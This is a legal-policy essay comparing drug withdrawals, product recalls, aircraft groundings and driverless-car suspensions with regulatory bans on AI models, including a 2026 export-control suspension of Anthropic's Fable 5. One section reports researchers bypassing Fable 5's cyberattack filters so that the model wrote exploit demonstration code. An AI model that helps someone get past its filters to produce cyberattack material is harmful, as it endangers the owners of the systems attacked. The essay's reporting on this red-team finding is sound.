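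In June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the plaintiffs could not bring the case, because they neither prescribed nor used mifepristone and had not shown that the FDA's rules injured them. Without the stay, women across the country would have had more restricted access for about 14 months because of a lawsuit the plaintiffs had no right to bring. But the ruling did not settle whether the looser rules were lawful. Several states took up the challenge, and their suits were still under way in 2026. The FDA also began a new review of the drug's safety in 2025.

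An AI regulator that approved Larch could face a similar lawsuit from people who thought the model was too dangerous. They would first have to show that its release was likely to injure them, which would be hard if the danger was an attack on unknown victims. A court might therefore dismiss the suit without considering whether Larch was safe. The stay would also help the developer more than in an ordinary appeal, because the regulator would be on the developer's side.

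### Artegodan

The German company Artegodan sold an appetite suppressant containing amfepramone. In March 2000 the European Commission ordered member states to withdraw this and several similar slimming drugs, after its scientific advisers concluded that the drugs did not work well enough over the long term to justify their risks. The Commission had reviewed the same drugs in 1996 over concerns about a rare and often fatal lung disease, but had required only new warnings and limits on prescribing.

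In June 2000 the president of the Court of First Instance suspended the withdrawal for Artegodan, because the precautions of 1996 were still in force and the Commission had not shown that they had become inadequate. Other manufacturers won suspensions that autumn. In April 2001 the president of the Court of Justice overturned several of them, putting the protection of public health ahead of the companies' losses. Artegodan lost its suspension in February 2002.

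The companies won the main case that November. The Court of First Instance held that the Commission had no power to order the withdrawals. It also found that the Commission had no new evidence about the drugs and had only changed its standard for judging them. In July 2003 the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal solely because the Commission lacked that power, so it did not endorse the view that the drugs should have stayed on sale.

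Artegodan then claimed about €1.4 million for the period when it could not sell its product. The General Court rejected the claim in 2010, and the Court of Justice dismissed the company's appeal in 2012. Winning the first case did not entitle Artegodan to damages, because the judges thought the legal and scientific questions had been too difficult for the Commission's mistakes to count as a sufficiently serious breach.

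Twelve years after the Commission's decision, Artegodan had received nothing for its lost sales, although the Commission had acted without legal power. If Larch's developer faced an unlawful ban in the EU, it would have good reason to ask for a suspension, since it could not count on compensation. The judges of 2001 may still have been right to put health first, because they could not know that the Commission would lose, but they should not have assumed that the companies would recover their money.

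### How far the comparison with AI goes

In drug cases, as in Larch's, judges must often rule while experts disagree. Corcoran could rule despite the disagreement because the FDA had published a range of estimated deaths and explained where the range came from. A regulator that banned Larch could similarly state the lowest risk it considered credible and explain why even that would justify the ban.

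People can also depend on a drug or an AI model. Califano's 90 days gave diabetics time to find another treatment, and his limited scheme protected those who could not. The hospital that reads scans with Larch would have similar needs. A regulator worried about cyberattacks could give it a few months to change systems while cutting off anonymous users at once. The withdrawal of Makena, by contrast, took effect the day the FDA announced it, and the agency advised patients with questions to talk to their healthcare providers. Immediate withdrawal was easier to justify in that case because the drug had no confirmed benefit.

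The comparison is weaker on evidence. Researchers could give Makena to one group of women and a placebo to another and count the premature births. No trial had properly measured phenformin's risk, but doctors had seen enough cases to estimate a death rate. There are no earlier cases from which to estimate the chance of a first AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Laboratory tests can show whether Larch can carry out parts of such an attack, but not how many people would try or how often they would succeed. There is also no equivalent of the death rates for penicillin and oral contraceptives that Heckler used to decide how much risk was too much.

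A drug also stays the same while a case continues. The Makena the FDA withdrew in 2023 was the same drug it had approved in 2011, so a slow trial's results were still relevant when they arrived. But Larch's developer could retrain the model or add a filter within weeks. The change might remove the danger before the court ruled, as Anthropic's new filter did with the bypass in Fable 5, but it could also make the regulator's tests outdated. A judge would have to know which version the evidence described and which version a stay would put back online.

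Finally, drugs are harder to copy than open-weight models, because patients use up each dose and somebody must manufacture the next one. Covis warned that pharmacies would mix their own versions of Makena if the FDA withdrew it, but the law gives the agency a way to prevent this. Pharmacists lose an important legal exemption if they prepare a drug on the FDA's list of products withdrawn as unsafe or ineffective, and the agency proposed adding phenformin to that list in 1998. The list works because pharmacists have licences to lose and need ingredients from suppliers. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs neither a licence nor a supplier to copy it again. A hosted model, however, is easier to withdraw than a drug, since the Makena already in clinics and pharmacies was still there after the FDA withdrew its approval on 6 April 2023.

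## Product recalls, grounded aircraft and suspended driverless cars

Unlike drugs, most consumer products go on sale in the United States without government approval, so regulators have no approval to suspend if a product proves dangerous. They have to order a recall, and a company that refuses can often keep selling the product while it fights the case. Regulators can ground aircraft and suspend driverless cars immediately, and the companies affected have mostly tried to return them to service by fixing them rather than by appealing.

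### Zen Magnets

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a company to stop selling a hazardous product and to repair it, replace it or refund buyers, but it must first offer the company a formal hearing. If the danger is too urgent to wait for a hearing, the agency has to go to federal court. It can ask for a preliminary injunction against further sales during the hearing process, or bring a separate case against an "imminently hazardous" product.

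Zen Magnets, a small Colorado company, sold sets of tiny, very strong magnetic balls as desk toys. If a child swallows two or more, the balls can attract each other through the walls of the intestine and perforate it. The dispute over recalling them lasted nine years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2012 | CPSC staff file a complaint seeking a recall |
| December 2014 | Hearing before an administrative law judge |
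| March 2016 | The judge rules mostly for Zen |
| October 2017 | The commissioners overrule him and order a recall |
| June 2018 | A federal judge overturns their order because one commissioner had prejudged the case |
| August 2020 | An appeals court finds no unfairness and reverses the federal judge |
| August 2021 | Zen recalls about 10 million magnets |

Zen kept selling magnets despite the complaint, and the CPSC never got an injunction against the company's own magnets. But in 2015 a federal judge barred Zen from selling one batch it had bought from a competitor, which then recalled the same product. The CPSC issued a national standard to keep such magnets off the market, but an appeals court struck it down in November 2016.

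By the time of the recall, the CPSC knew of two children who had needed surgery after swallowing Zen's magnets. The agency later estimated that American hospitals treated about 2,400 magnet ingestions a year from 2017 to 2021. Few hospital records identify the brand, and other companies sold similar products, so nobody can say how many injuries an earlier recall of Zen's magnets would have prevented.

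The CPSC stopped a larger company much faster in 2012 by asking shops to stop selling its similar toy, Buckyballs. Several large retailers agreed, and the manufacturer closed at the end of that year, before any hearing. A regulator without the power to ban Larch could similarly ask cloud companies to stop reselling it. A court would then have no order to suspend, as with OpenAI's delayed release in June 2026.

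### Contested car recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a carmaker to notify owners of a safety defect and fix it free of charge. If the carmaker refuses, NHTSA has to enforce the order in court, where it must prove the defect afresh.

The best-known dispute was over General Motors' X-cars, small cars that included the Chevrolet Citation. NHTSA believed that the rear wheels of the 1980 models locked too early under braking and made the cars skid. General Motors recalled some but refused to recall the rest. In August 1983 the government sued to force a recall of about 1.1 million cars. A judge ruled for General Motors in April 1987 because the government had not proved that the cars were more likely to skid than comparable models. An appeals court agreed in 1988, when the cars were about eight years old.

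Owners kept driving the X-cars throughout the litigation. Because the government lost, the delay did not leave a proven defect in circulation, as it probably did with Zen's magnets. If the government had won, a repair would have come too late for many owners, whose cars would already have been scrapped.

Congress allows NHTSA to order the carmaker to send owners a provisional notice during such a case. The notice describes the alleged defect and the risk, suggests precautions and explains that the company is contesting the finding in court. A court that suspended a ban on Larch could require a similar notice to customers, so that the hospital that reads scans with Larch could prepare a backup. A notice would help potential victims of a cyberattack much less, because they are not Larch's customers and could do little with a general warning.

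A repair order also costs a company less than a ban. If the regulator ordered Larch's developer to add a filter, the developer could comply at once, keep most of its revenue and remove the filter if it won its appeal. A judge would therefore have less reason to suspend that order than to suspend a complete ban.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Software acting on a faulty sensor reading had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying. In December its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over several decades. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157.

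China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency had found no basis for doing the same. He changed his mind on 13 March because of new evidence. Refined satellite data showed that the Ethiopian aircraft had followed a flight path similar to that of the Lion Air aircraft, and wreckage suggested that its controls had been in a similar position. Investigators had not yet established the cause. Elwell's emergency order took effect immediately and had no end date.

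Boeing had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but it publicly supported the grounding. A legal victory would have helped it little, because an American court could not have lifted the European or Chinese groundings and passengers would still have been afraid to fly.

The aircraft's return to service therefore depended on the repair. Boeing at first expected to finish new software within weeks. In June 2019, however, simulator tests revealed another problem with the flight-control computer, and engineers later found that some wiring also needed changes. The FAA published its proposed fixes in August 2020, took public comments, and rescinded the order on 18 November 2020, 20 months after issuing it. The new software compared two sensors instead of relying on one, and pilots could override it. Airlines had to modify each aircraft and retrain their pilots before the aircraft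 could carry passengers again.

A later grounding was much shorter because the FAA could specify the remedy sooner. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. Eighteen days later it approved a procedure for inspecting and repairing them, and airlines returned the first aircraft to service within days.

Two nearly new aircraft had crashed within five months, so the FAA could ground the MAX before investigators knew the cause. Larch's regulator might have to act before any accident. It would then need other evidence that the model was dangerous, and it would have no accident investigation to help it decide what the developer had to fix.

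### California's suspension of Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless-car companies need to test their cars and carry passengers. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

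The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over following a crash. The *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two reasons: the attempt to pull over suggested that Cruise's cars might not respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians, and Cruise had not disclosed it when officials watched a video of the crash. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video, CalMatters (2023) reported. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but had not pointed out the dragging, and that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it.

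Cruise had five days to request a hearing on its permit to carry passengers, and the DMV would have had to hold it within 21 days of the request, so by 19 November at the latest. A request would not have stayed the suspension. The hearing officer would have been the DMV's director or a department employee. The California Code of Regulations' *Administrative Procedures for a Suspension or Revocation of Permit* would have required Cruise to show why the suspension should not continue. Cruise had 60 days to request a separate hearing on its driverless testing permit.

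Cruise did not take up the five-day offer of a hearing. It instead stopped its driverless cars nationwide, according to Electrek (2023). A hearing might have settled the dispute over the video, but the suspension could have remained even if Cruise had won that dispute, because the DMV had separately found the cars unsafe.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the car pull over, but its permits stayed suspended. The California DMV had said in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that there was "no set time for a suspension" and that Cruise would have to satisfy the department before it could return. Cruise also agreed to pay a state fine of $112,500, which The Drive calculates in *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back* as $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi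 business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides in California.

Cruise changed the faulty software within weeks but never regained the regulator's trust. If Larch's developer hid a failed safety test, a quick patch would probably not end the ban either, because officials would have less reason to believe the company's evidence that the patch worked.

### California's freeway ban on Waymo

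When the DMV needed to act against Cruise immediately, its rules allowed it to suspend a permit but did not mention partial restrictions. Under new rules adopted in April 2026, the DMV can instead limit a company's roads, hours or fleet size, or the weather in which its cars operate. The DMV used this kind of restriction against Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company.

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every California freeway. The restriction covers carrying passengers and driverless testing,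 but Waymo can still test with a trained person behind the wheel.

The DMV based the order on repeated incursions into construction zones, which it called an "imminent hazard to public safety," the phrase its new rules use for restrictions that apply immediately. For less urgent orders, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires 30 days' notice. A company that requests a hearing within ten days gets one before the order takes effect, and if the department has not decided by then, it must suspend the order. For an imminent hazard, the company has five days to request a hearing, waits up to 21 days for it, and gets no stay, the same terms that applied to Cruise.

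If Waymo received the order on the day it was issued, its five-day limit for requesting a hearing ended on 16 November, the day before the DMV announced the restriction publicly. Waymo announced no appeal and said it was working with the department to resume freeway driving. Five days is a short time for a company that has to study its own data before it knows whether the regulator is right. It also leaves almost no time for others, such as passengers who depend on the service, to object.

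To get back on the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Under the new rules, the DMV "shall lift" a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem. But the rules set no deadline for that decision, so a slow review could keep a repaired car off the freeway.

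Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. The company might have found it hard to explain why software that California considered hazardous was safe in Arizona. Waymo kept operating on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. A suspension like Cruise's would have halted the California part of that service over a problem the DMV had found only on freeways.

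### Two kinds of safety evidence

Waymo has often defended itself with its overall safety record. It calculates that its cars have 82% fewer crashes causing injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer serious crashes. The DMV relies on the cars' repeated failures. After Waymo cars entered construction zones on 18 May, the department imposed an earlier set of restrictions and the company paused its freeway rides. In June Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA describing more than a dozen such incidents. It updated its software and returned to the freeways in late July, but the problem recurred about fourteen weeks later.

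Both sides could be right. Waymo's figures cover all its driverless miles, most of them far from freeway construction zones. Its cars could therefore be safer than human drivers on average and still be unusually dangerous to road workers. Nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident, but a car that enters a closure at freeway speed could easily kill someone.

The average still matters when estimating the harm the ban does. Passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway may now drive themselves or hire a human driver. If Waymo's safety advantage also holds on freeways, some of them will be injured because of the ban. To compare the two harms, the DMV would need to know how often Waymos and human drivers enter closures per freeway mile, and how many trips the ban has shifted to human drivers. It has published no such comparison. Still, the failure of an earlier fix was a good reason to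 stop freeway driving while Waymo tried again.

Larch's developer might similarly present statistics showing that 99.99% of conversations with the model are harmless. Those figures would help a judge estimate how much legitimate users would lose from a ban, but they would not resolve a regulator's concern about the rare user who wants help attacking a power grid.

### Recalls by software update

In a vehicle recall, American law requires the carmaker to notify owners and fix the defect, but not necessarily to take the car back. A carmaker can therefore carry out a recall by sending new software over the internet. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because of Autosteer, a feature that keeps a car in its lane. NHTSA had spent more than two years investigating crashes in which drivers using Tesla's driver-assistance system had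 not paid enough attention. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to send an update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers. Owners kept their cars, Tesla continued selling new ones, and Autosteer stayed available.

This avoided a court case like the one over the X-cars, but NHTSA soon doubted whether the update had worked. In April 2024 it opened an investigation into the recall itself, citing 20 crashes in updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. The number of crashes alone does not prove that the update failed, since even a successful update would not prevent every crash. NHTSA would need to compare the crash rates before and after the update.

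California's permit rules let the DMV immediately suspend driverless cars whose driving software is under an open federal recall, but only the affected cars. This gives companies a reason to install updates quickly, but it could also discourage them from admitting a defect before they have a fix.

### Patching and copying an AI model

A hosted model is even easier to update than a Tesla, because the developer can replace it on its own servers and no user can keep the old version. Suppose Larch's developer receives the ban on 1 March, produces a patch in five days, and gives it to an independent laboratory that needs 30 days to test it. If the patch passes, Larch could return on 5 April. The ban would then cost the developer about $26 million of the $200 million at stake over the nine-month appeal. Even a fast court would struggle to hear a full appeal in those five weeks.

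The laboratory's 30 days are worth the delay. Waymo and NHTSA both had reason to think an update had fixed a problem, but more incidents followed. A patch for an AI model can be harder to trust, because people deliberately look for ways around it. Those who want Larch's help with a cyberattack will keep rewording their requests until one works. The laboratory should therefore try new attacks as well as the one that led to the ban.

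The repair route also requires the regulator to state what would count as a fix. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and policies and found that none fully explains when a stopped system may resume. He describes the return of Anthropic's Fable 5 as a rare example of a system reopening in stages, based on evidence. If Larch's regulator won't set conditions, the developer's only practical way to resume is to go to court.

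Even when the conditions are clear, a developer still needs a ruling on whether the ban should apply during its appeal if it thinks the regulator had no power to issue the ban, or if the ability that worries officials is also what customers pay for. For example, a version of Larch that could no longer find security flaws might satisfy the regulator but be useless to a security company.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a patched version but cannot replace the copies people already have. The 737 MAX grounding worked because the few hundred aircraft belonged to airlines that needed the FAA's permission to fly them. The DMV likewise dealt with only one operator in each suspension. Zen's magnets were already in people's homes, so the recall depended on owners returning them. Unlike the magnets, the original Larch could also be copied, and a user planning an attack would have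 good reason to prefer it to the patched version.

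## Short release cycles and appeals that end without a ruling

Anthropic also got its Fable 5 model back into service by changing the product. The US government lifted its June 2026 order after 18 days, and no judge ever decided whether it was lawful. Other AI disputes could easily end the same way. Leading developers now replace their best models every few months, an ordinary appeal takes most of a year, and a court generally loses its power to decide a case once the dispute is over.

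### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had automated filters that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks, along with many harmless requests that looked similar. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that defend computer systems.

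Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's filters. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of the report. President Trump's adviser David Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes Sacks's claim that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

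At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to a customer's court complaint described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The requirement had no end date and would last until the department sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

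Axios' *Scoop* reported that developers' automated work stopped partway through and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating.

Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. But it argued that recalling every model with one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to bypasses.

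Anthropic later repeated the Amazon researchers' work on other models. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the findings are correct, the ban removed little danger, because an attacker could have got the same help from other models.

The government disclosed less about its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, S&P Global (2026) reported. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed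 that both were extraordinarily strong. The government could still be right, since strong safeguards can have one serious gap, but the researchers' reported assessment makes the missing evidence more important.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline while Anthropic finished a new filter. By Anthropic's count, the filter blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day.

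Anthropic accepted conditions in return. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists the commitments in Lutnick's final letter. The company would look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Anthropic also announced that it would give government testers early access to its most capable future models, along with staff and computing power to help them. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

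These terms went far beyond the bypass. A judge reviewing the 12 June order could have upheld or blocked it, but could not have required Anthropic to hand over future models for testing.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has regularly sent such letters to American chip companies about specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but it had never before used one to cut off every foreign national.

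As legal authority, Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technologies and a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses Fable 5 would enable, or why a rule about a few countries justified excluding Canadians and Britons.

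The main legal dispute is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A user sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but never receives the model's weights. Under the department's regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology is an export only if it "releases" the technology. The department explained in 2016 that potential access is not enough, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that the rules do not cover. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not already cover it.

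The department has two plausible replies. A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, a practice called distillation, so access may eventually reveal much of what the weights contain. The regulations also define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which Rozenshtein thinks arguably covers some of a model's answers, such as working help with a cyber weapon. But Lutnick restricted all of both models, including their help with spreadsheets and essays. To defend such a broad order, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers, and that argument would depend on the same disputed bypass.

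### How little a court could review

A developer challenging an export-control order has fewer legal arguments than one challenging most other federal orders. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code excludes actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on rulemaking and judicial review, so the developer can't ask a court for a section 705 stay or argue that the department acted arbitrarily or explained its decision poorly. The statute has two exceptions, mainly for civil penalties, so a company that ignored the order could insist on a formal hearing before paying a fine, but it would also risk prosecution.

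In the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), a company with a spinning mill in the Xinjiang region of China lost its bid for a preliminary injunction against export restrictions that the Commerce Department had imposed because of alleged forced labour. Judge Gregory Katsas, who ruled against Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that courts can still stop an official who plainly exceeds his powers, which lawyers call *ultra vires* review, but only if the official violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. An ordinary misreading of the law isn't enough. Katsas quoted an earlier comparison of such claims to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Judges also defer to the government on national security.

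This standard removes much of the advantage that developers gained when *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Under *ultra vires* review, a developer must show an obvious violation, not just offer the better reading. Katsas also doubted that the department's breaking one of its own regulations could ever count as such a violation. That is a serious problem for Anthropic's side, because the argument that using Fable 5 is not a "release" rests largely on regulations.

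A claim based on the statute might do better. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires before officials identify an emerging technology to control. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary. The department could argue that it had imposed only an interim control, which the act treats separately.

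Constitutional claims also survive, because courts treat them as excluded only when Congress clearly intended that. In *Ralls*, the wind-farm case, the company won access to unclassified evidence even though the statute barred review of the president's decision. Anthropic could have argued that 90 minutes' notice and a verbal description of the evidence violated due process. The government would have replied that it may act first in an emergency and hold a hearing afterwards. Even if Anthropic had won, the court might only have made officials explain themselves while Fable 5 stayed offline.

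Anthropic could also have appealed within the Commerce Department. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, a company has 45 days to appeal to the department's under secretary for industry and security. The order remains in force unless he grants a stay, he can refuse to hold a hearing, and his only deadline is to decide "within a reasonable time". Anthropic would have been asking the under secretary, Kessler, to overrule his boss, Lutnick. If the case later reached court, the government could show a judge classified evidence without letting Anthropic see it.

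Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, so it was willing to take the government to court. It probably negotiated this time because the review was narrow and it wanted the model back quickly.

### The customer lawsuit by Legion LegalTech

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead, and Anthropic did not join the case. Legion, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It was building its product with Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set aside the order, arguing that no export rule covered access to a model on a company's own servers. It also sought a preliminary injunction, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

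Legion based its irreparable harm argument on the speed of AI development. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact". The claim is reasonable in general. If a rival uses a better model to finish its product first and sign up the customers, a later judgment will not bring those customers back.

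The claim was weaker on Legion's own facts. The order came three days after Fable 5's release, so Legion had barely started to depend on the model. Anthropic's older models stayed online. Legion's competitors had also lost Fable 5, so Legion could fall behind only those that used another developer's models. A judge would have wanted to know what Legion could do with Fable 5 that it could not do with the next best model, and how much business the difference was worth. Still, Legion could not recover even a modest loss from the federal government.

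No judge answered these questions. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had never been just about Legion and that every company building on American AI faced the same threat. But a court would have had to find that Legion itself still had a live dispute before ruling, even if a ruling would have clarified the law for those other companies.

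### When a lifted ban ends the case

Federal courts can decide a case only while the parties have something at stake. Once they don't, the case is moot and the court must dismiss it. Suppose a federal regulator lifts its ban on an AI system in August, four months before the court expects to rule. The developer can sell the system again and cannot claim damages from the federal government, so the regulator will argue that the case is moot.

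If Larch merely becomes outdated, the case isn't moot. The Supreme Court held in *Chafin v. Chafin* (2013) that a case is not moot as long as the parties have a concrete interest, however small, in the outcome. A developer that still wants to offer an old model to a few customers has such an interest. If it has permanently retired the model, it will usually need one of two exceptions to mootness.

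The first exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". It comes from *Southern Pacific Terminal Co. v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1911), in which the commission had ordered a Texas port company to stop favouring one exporter. The order lasted two years and had expired before the Supreme Court ruled. The justices decided the case anyway, because otherwise the commission could keep issuing short orders that no court would review.

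In *Weinstein v. Bradford* (1975), the Supreme Court set out a two-part test for an exception to mootness. The challenged action must be too short to litigate fully before it ends, and there must be a reasonable expectation that the same person will face the same action again. A North Carolina prisoner had sued over how the state considered prisoners for parole. By the time his case reached the Supreme Court, he had been released and there was no sign that he would come before the parole board again, so his case was moot. The Federal Circuit (2021) describes the exception as one for "exceptional situations".

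*Kingdomware v. United States* (2016) applied the test to government contracts. Kingdomware, a small veteran-owned company, claimed that the Department of Veterans Affairs should have reserved certain contracts for businesses like it. Other companies had already finished the work, according to FindLaw's summary, so no court could give Kingdomware the contracts. The Supreme Court still decided the case because the contracts had lasted less than two years and Kingdomware would probably bid for similar ones. The Justice Department agreed in its *Supplemental Reply Brief for the United States* that the case was not moot.

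The exception can also let a court decide an appeal about interim relief that it might otherwise dismiss as moot. The Tenth Circuit used it to decide such an appeal over a contract to feed soldiers at Fort Riley, Kansas, although the parties disagreed about whether later events had ended their dispute.

Under *Kingdomware*, Legion would seem to have met the first part of the test easily, since 18 days is much less than two years. But the government could reply that Lutnick's order had no end date and was short only because the two sides reached an agreement, so a court could have reviewed it if it had stayed in force. Judges often ask whether this kind of action is usually too short to review, rather than whether one example was, and one case is not enough to show how long bans on AI models usually last.

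### When officials stop voluntarily

The other exception fits the Fable 5 dispute better. A case does not automatically become moot when the defendant stops the challenged conduct, because the defendant could resume it once the court dismisses the case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, challenged his inclusion on the No Fly List, which bars suspected threats from air travel. The government took him off the list and said it would not put him back based on the information it had at the time. The Supreme Court let his case continue. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the government had a "formidable burden" to show that it could not reasonably be expected to repeat the conduct (Howe, 2024, *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward*).

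Lutnick expressly reserved the right to restrict the models again, and did not make even the limited promise that proved insufficient in *Fikre*. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A court could reasonably have concluded that the government might repeat its conduct, and allowed Legion's case to continue.

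The government's best reply would have been that it lifted the order because the facts had changed. Anthropic had blocked the bypass, so officials would need a new reason for a new ban. A judge might have accepted that if Legion had challenged only the evidence about the bypass. The argument is much less convincing against Legion's main claim, that the government has no power over access to hosted models.

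Once Fable 5 was back, Legion could no longer show that it needed an immediate injunction, even if its case was still live. It would have had to pay for a long case that it would probably lose under the *ultra vires* standard. A small company may sensibly stop at that point, even if its legal question matters to the whole industry.

### Whether a successor model raises the same dispute

Suppose the developer retires Larch during the appeal and releases a stronger model, Larch 2. Whether the old case can continue depends on the developer's argument. If the developer argues that the regulator has no statutory power to ban hosted models, a ruling would settle the question for both models, because the regulator could use the same disputed power against Larch 2. A ruling on whether the regulator misread one test of Larch would have little bearing on Larch 2, which will have different abilities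 and new test results.

Courts do not require the next dispute to match in every detail. In *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007), an advocacy group had sued in July 2004 over a law restricting certain broadcast advertisements shortly before elections. That year's election passed before the case ended, but the Supreme Court still ruled because the group planned "materially similar" advertisements. Larch's developer could likewise show that it plans another hosted model with comparable abilities and that the regulator has threatened to treat that model the same way.

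A developer should therefore include a claim about the regulator's power or procedure even if it thinks its best argument is that Larch is safe, because the safety claim may become moot if the developer drops Larch. Courts are then more likely to settle who can ban AI models than what evidence of danger justifies a ban, which is unfortunate for everyone else.

### Erasing a ruling that came too soon

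A developer that wins in court can lose the benefit of the ruling if the ban ends during the regulator's appeal. In *United States v. Munsingwear* (1950), the government had lost a case over price controls and appealed, but the controls on the product ended before the appeals court ruled. The Supreme Court said the usual practice in such cases is to vacate, or cancel, the lower court's ruling, so that it does not bind a party whose appeal was never decided. The government had not asked for this in time, so the ruling against it remained binding.

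President Trump's travel restrictions of 2017 show how the practice can help the government. An appeals court had upheld an injunction against his 90-day ban on entry from six mainly Muslim countries. The ban expired on 24 September, and he issued a new version the same day. On 10 October the Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's ruling without deciding whether it was right. Opponents had to start again by challenging the new version, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2018.

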